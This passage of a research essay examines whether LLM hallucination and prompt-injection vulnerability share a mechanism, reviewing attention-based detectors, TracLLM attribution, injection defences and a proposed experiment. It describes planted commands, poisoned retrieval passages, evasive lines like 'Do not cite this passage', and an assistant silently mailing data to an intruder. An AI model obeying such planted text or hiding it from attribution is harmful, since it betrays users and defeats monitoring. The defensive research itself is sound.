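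In Kalai and colleagues' example, the losses are 9 and 1, so the threshold is 90%. If a successful attack is 99 times as bad as a dropped sentence, the system should keep the sentence only when it is more than 99% likely to be safe. The same formula would fit a doctor deciding whether to operate. The probability that an answer is correct and the probability that a sentence is safe depend on quite different evidence, and a model could estimate one well and the other badly.

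These meanings lead to different predictions:

| What the faults share | What should happen |
|---|---|
| A representation | Editing it changes both faults, and training it on one improves the other |
| A training pressure | Rewarding restraint reduces both, even if the model represents sources no better |
| A design feature | Separate channels for different sources reduce both |
| Only a description | Either fault can change while the other stays the same |

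### Looking back at the page

Research on attention seems to offer a shared mechanism, because fabrication and injection both go with unusual patterns in where a model looks. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, detect unsupported text by comparing a model's attention to its input with its attention to the reply it has written so far. For each attention head, they calculate a lookback ratio at every new token:

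LR = A(context) / (A(context) + A(new))

A(context) is the average attention per input token, and A(new) is the average per reply token. Suppose the input has 500 tokens, the reply has 40, and a head gives 90% of its attention to the input. The averages are 0.0018 and 0.0025, so the ratio is 0.0018 / (0.0018 + 0.0025), or about 0.42.

A linear classifier uses the lookback ratios of all 1,024 attention heads in Llama-2-7B to predict whether a stretch of the reply is unsupported. To train it, Chuang and colleagues had the chat version of the model summarise news articles and answer questions from documents. GPT-4o marked the unsupported parts and judged only about half of the summaries correct. A classifier trained on the answers detected unsupported parts of the summaries with an AUC of 0.85, and one trained on the summaries scored 0.82 on the answers. Classifiers that used the model's hidden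 states did about as well. The lookback classifier's AUC fell to 0.66 when it had to judge arbitrary eight-token chunks instead of passages already marked out.

Chuang and colleagues also used the classifier to choose among possible continuations. The model wrote eight versions of the next eight tokens, and the software kept the one with the best score. On a second set of news articles, this raised the share of correct summaries from 49.0% to 58.6%. The result shows that the signal is useful, but not that inattention causes fabrication, because the software selected among finished chunks and did not change the model's attention.

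The research covered only cases in which the input contains the right facts. The airline's page has no deadline, so the assistant could attend to every word and still have to guess.

For injections, the published code for Hung and colleagues' Attention Tracker also uses a ratio, according to *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*:

FS = A(instruction) / (A(instruction) + A(data))

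Here each A is a total rather than an average, and the software measures attention at the end of the input, before the model has written anything. The formula is otherwise the same. The lookback ratio counts the fares page as context, so attention to it is a sign that the reply is grounded, whereas the focus score counts the page as data, so attention to it is a sign of an attack.

So the two detectors detect different faults. A model that fabricates attends too little to the retrieved page, while a model under attack attends too much to one sentence on it. Training the assistant to attend more to retrieved pages might therefore reduce fabrication but make hijacking worse.

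The signal for injections is also unreliable. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* found that Attention Tracker performed close to chance on AgentDojo for most of the model families it tested, because long tool outputs violate the method's assumptions about attention. However, that test used models from 2023 and 2024 and only 51 samples, and Gupta and Tembey got much better results with newer models.

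Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, go further and use one kind of monitor to detect both hallucinations and jailbreaks. Their network takes a model's attention patterns as input and works even on models it wasn't trained on. Across 16 models it beat every other method they tried. But the monitor needs labelled examples of the fault it is meant to detect, so its success with both faults doesn't show that they produce similar attention patterns or share a cause. Training the monitor on one fault and testing it on the other would be far more informative.

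Bar-Shalom and colleagues also compared lookback ratios for the same hallucinated token in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and heads. Ratios at matching positions had a correlation of 0.04. If a shared mechanism exists, researchers would have to find it separately in each model.

### Tracing an answer to planted text

A planted falsehood and a planted command can both make a model give a wrong answer. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, built a method that finds the responsible text in both cases. It searches a long context for the K passages that contributed most to an answer:

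1. It divides the passages into more than K groups.
2. It scores each group by how much more probable the answer becomes when the group joins other parts of the context.
3. It keeps the K groups with the highest scores and discards the rest.
4. It splits each remaining group in half and repeats the process until every group is a single passage.

A passage may matter only when combined with another. For example, "Alice is taller than Bob" does little to show that Alice is taller than Charlie without "Bob is taller than Charlie". TracLLM averages only the largest fifth of the increases it measures for a passage, so that the many combinations in which the passage does nothing don't hide the few in which it matters.

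In one set of tests, Wang and colleagues planted a command to give a particular wrong answer five times in documents of more than 10,000 words on average. In the other, they added five false passages to a database, from which software retrieved 50 texts for each question. The following table shows the share of the selected passages that were planted, for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Planted commands | Planted falsehoods |
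|---|---|---|
| TracLLM | 94% to 98% | 78% to 89% |
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 21% to 25% | 61% to 74% |

TracLLM can trace both failures, but that is not evidence that they share a cause. It detects that an answer depended on a passage, whatever the reason. It can also trace a correct answer to the true passage that supports it.

TracLLM would not help with the invented 90-day deadline. It always returns K passages, so it would return some part of the context even though the deadline came from none of it. Trinh and colleagues found that TracLLM and similar methods can barely detect whether a passage's information was already in the model's weights.

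The model's own citations differ more between the two attacks. Llama could often name the false passage behind an answer but could rarely name the command. Difficulty probably explains a good part of this gap, which might otherwise suggest separate mechanisms. The documents with commands had over a hundred passages to choose from, compared with 50 in the other attack, and GPT-4o did much better than Llama on the commands, at 63% to 83%. GPT-4o's figures fell to between 44% and 57% when the attacker added instructions such as "Do not cite this passage".

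### Defences that crossed over

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue most directly for a common mechanism in *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks*. They tested whether defences against hallucination also reduce jailbreaks, and vice versa, in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, two small models that accept images and text. A prompt designed to prevent jailbreaks raised LLaVA's share of correct answers on a hallucination test from 19.6% to 32.4%. A method designed to reduce hallucination cut the success rate of one jailbreak on MiniGPT-4 from 74.8% to 25.2%, compared with 23.6% for a defence designed to prevent jailbreaks.

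The effect transfers in both directions. More frequent refusals can't explain the increase in correct answers, but they could explain the reduction in jailbreaks. The main experiments can't rule this out because they don't measure how many harmless requests the treated models refused.

The connection to source tracking is also weak. A jailbreak often comes from the user, and the model may correctly identify the user as its source. None of the defences marks where text came from, and the hallucinations were mistakes about images, such as which of two lines is longer. Jin and colleagues support their case with a proof that the two faults involve similar optimisation problems, but the proof concerns a limit in which attention concentrates on one token and the output on one word. In that limit, two measures that both reward concentration on a target will tend to look alike, whatever causes the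 faults.

### Each fault without the other

Models can fabricate facts without any outside text. DeepSeek-V3 invented birthdays for Adam Kalai when it had no document to misread and no third party to mistake for the user. Separating trusted and untrusted text into two channels would have made no difference, because the untrusted channel would have been empty. This is strong evidence against the idea that fabrication and hijacked instructions share a design feature as their cause, at least if that feature is the mixing of commands and data.

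An injection can succeed without the model making a false claim. In one of Hermon and colleagues' tests, the model has to list the universities in a text where someone has inserted the question "What state is Stanford University in?" A model that answers "California" has obeyed the planted text, but its answer is true. The airline's assistant could also silently mail a booking record to an intruder without claiming anything.

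These cases show that neither fault is simply a result of the other. Both could still stem from a shared representation, because one weakness can cause different faults on different occasions.

A simple rival to the thesis also remains possible, in which each fault has its own cause. On this account, models fabricate facts because training and tests reward guessing, and they follow planted commands because developers haven't trained them in a good policy about whom to trust. Both explanations could be true of a model that always tracks the source of its information correctly.

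Some good evidence supports the explanation for injection. Guo and colleagues' training gave GPT-5-Mini no new marks of origin, yet the model became much better at resisting one set of injections. The simplest interpretation is that it could already tell the roles apart and had to learn how to act on them. But the training might also have made it pay more attention to its role tags, and nobody examined its activations to check.

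A trust policy can't fully explain why models obey planted instructions either. A model that has learned never to obey web pages will still obey a page that it mistakes for the user. This seems to have happened when commercial models obeyed imitations of the user about as often as they obeyed the user. When Zverev and colleagues changed only the embeddings of a planted instruction, their model obeyed it more often, even though its training, and therefore its policy, was the same.

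Fabrication is easier than injection to explain without poor source tracking. Rewarded guessing accounts for both the birthday and the 90 days, and better source tracking would help only if the model can't tell its guesses from its knowledge. The features for unknown names suggest that models often can, if imperfectly. Poor source tracking therefore seems to contribute more to injection than to fabrication, which is a problem for the thesis that it causes both equally.

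### Looking for transfer

If the faults share a representation, training that improves it for instructions should also reduce fabrication. The training experiments on instructions could have tested this, but their main results don't include a measure of fabrication. Guo and colleagues report on instruction conflicts, attacks, needless refusals, safety, science, maths and conversation. Zverev and colleagues report on separation, usefulness and attacks. The science score comes closest, but a wrong guess and an admission of not knowing count the same in it.

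*TRACER* reduced both false answers and obedience to commands, but its training included both, so it doesn't show whether training on one improves the other. Hermon and colleagues came closest to testing this. They measured whether defences against injection also change how well a model handles text as data. For example, a model translating an email has to translate the sentence "Ignore the other reviews" without obeying it. It can fail by obeying the sentence or by leaving it out.

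They built 1,168 examples in which these outcomes produce different outputs. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Version | Obeyed the planted text | Left it out | Handled it as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
| ASIDE | 5.7% | 24.7% | 39.6% |
| Segment embeddings | 14.0% | 20.3% | 53.6% |
| SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% |

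The rows don't add up to 100% because a model can both translate a planted question and answer it, and some outputs fit no category. ASIDE and segment embeddings mark the source of each token. SecAlign trains the model to prefer replies that follow the legitimate instruction, and DefensiveTokens adds a few specially trained tokens to the input.

Every defence made the model obey planted text less often and omit it more often. ASIDE reduced the share of planted text that the model handled as data by about 11 percentage points, and by 19 points in Qwen 2.5 7B. It should have raised that share if marking the origin of text more clearly helped a model treat a page as evidence. SecAlign, which works mainly through preference training, did raise it.

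This counts modestly against premise 5. The table shows that a mark can make a model less likely to follow instructions in a document without making it use the document any better. However, the table doesn't measure fabrication, and omitting a sentence is different from making one up. If the airline's assistant skips parts of the fares page, it could even have more gaps to fill with guesses.

Hermon and colleagues then trained the SecAlign version of Llama further, teaching it to prefer handling planted text as data over leaving it out, and leaving it out over obeying it. On editing tasks, which this training didn't include, the share of planted text that the model handled as data rose from 43.2% to 80.6%, while obedience stayed around 1%. So a model can learn both to resist planted commands and to handle them as data, and the second skill carries over to new tasks. But the model had to be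 taught the second skill separately, because learning to resist commands didn't produce it.

### An experiment to decide between them

A decisive experiment would train marks of origin on one fault, measure the other, and then edit the marks directly. It could work as follows:

1. **Mark the sources.** Take an open model and rotate its token embeddings as ASIDE does, with a different rotation for the customer's messages and for web pages.
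2. **Train on commands only.** Put the same sentences sometimes in the customer's message and sometimes in a page. Reward the model for obeying the customer and for handling the page's sentence as data. Leave out any question whose answer is missing.
3. **Train a control.** Use the same examples, but assign the rotations at random, so that they carry no information about the source. This copy will learn any general caution that the examples teach.
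4. **Measure factual errors without further training.** In one test, the customer mentions having heard of a 90-day deadline, and the assistant must not credit it to the airline's page. In another, nobody mentions a deadline and the page has none. Zhang and colleagues' paired contexts are suitable for this test because they also show how often a model withholds an answer that the page does contain. In the last test, there is no page at all.
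5. **Edit the mark.** Shift the hidden states along the direction that separates identical sentences from the two sources, with random shifts as a control, and count changes in factual errors as well as obedience.

Zverev and colleagues have already found a direction in Llama 3.1 8B that is active on instructions. It was wrongly active on 39% of the tokens in planted instructions in a version of the model with ordinary markers, compared with 15% in the ASIDE version. But they derived the direction from texts that differed in wording, so it may partly reflect how instructions are worded, and the experiment would need a new one.

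In the reverse experiment, which matters just as much, researchers would train another copy of the model only on the paired contexts. They would then count how often it obeyed planted commands and how often it carried out the same requests when they came from the customer.

| Result | Best explanation |
|---|---|
| Real marks reduce obeyed commands, miscredited claims and invented deadlines, and editing the mark changes all three | One representation serves facts and instructions |
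| Real marks reduce obeyed commands and miscredited claims, but not invented deadlines | One representation covers sources within the context, and memory works differently |
| Real marks reduce only obeyed commands | The faults have separate causes |
| Both faults fall by the same amount with real and random marks | One training pressure, or plain caution if the model also withholds correct answers and refuses proper requests |

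The second result seems most likely. The model has to tell the customer's words from the page's words whether they are claims or commands, so a mark that helps with one has a good chance of helping with the other. Avoiding the invented deadline requires the model to tell knowledge from guesswork, which the training on commands would not teach.

A failure to transfer would mean little unless the training on commands had clearly worked and the model could learn the factual tests when trained on them directly. Neither condition requires a large model. Zverev and colleagues have published their code and used models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, small enough for a university laboratory to train.
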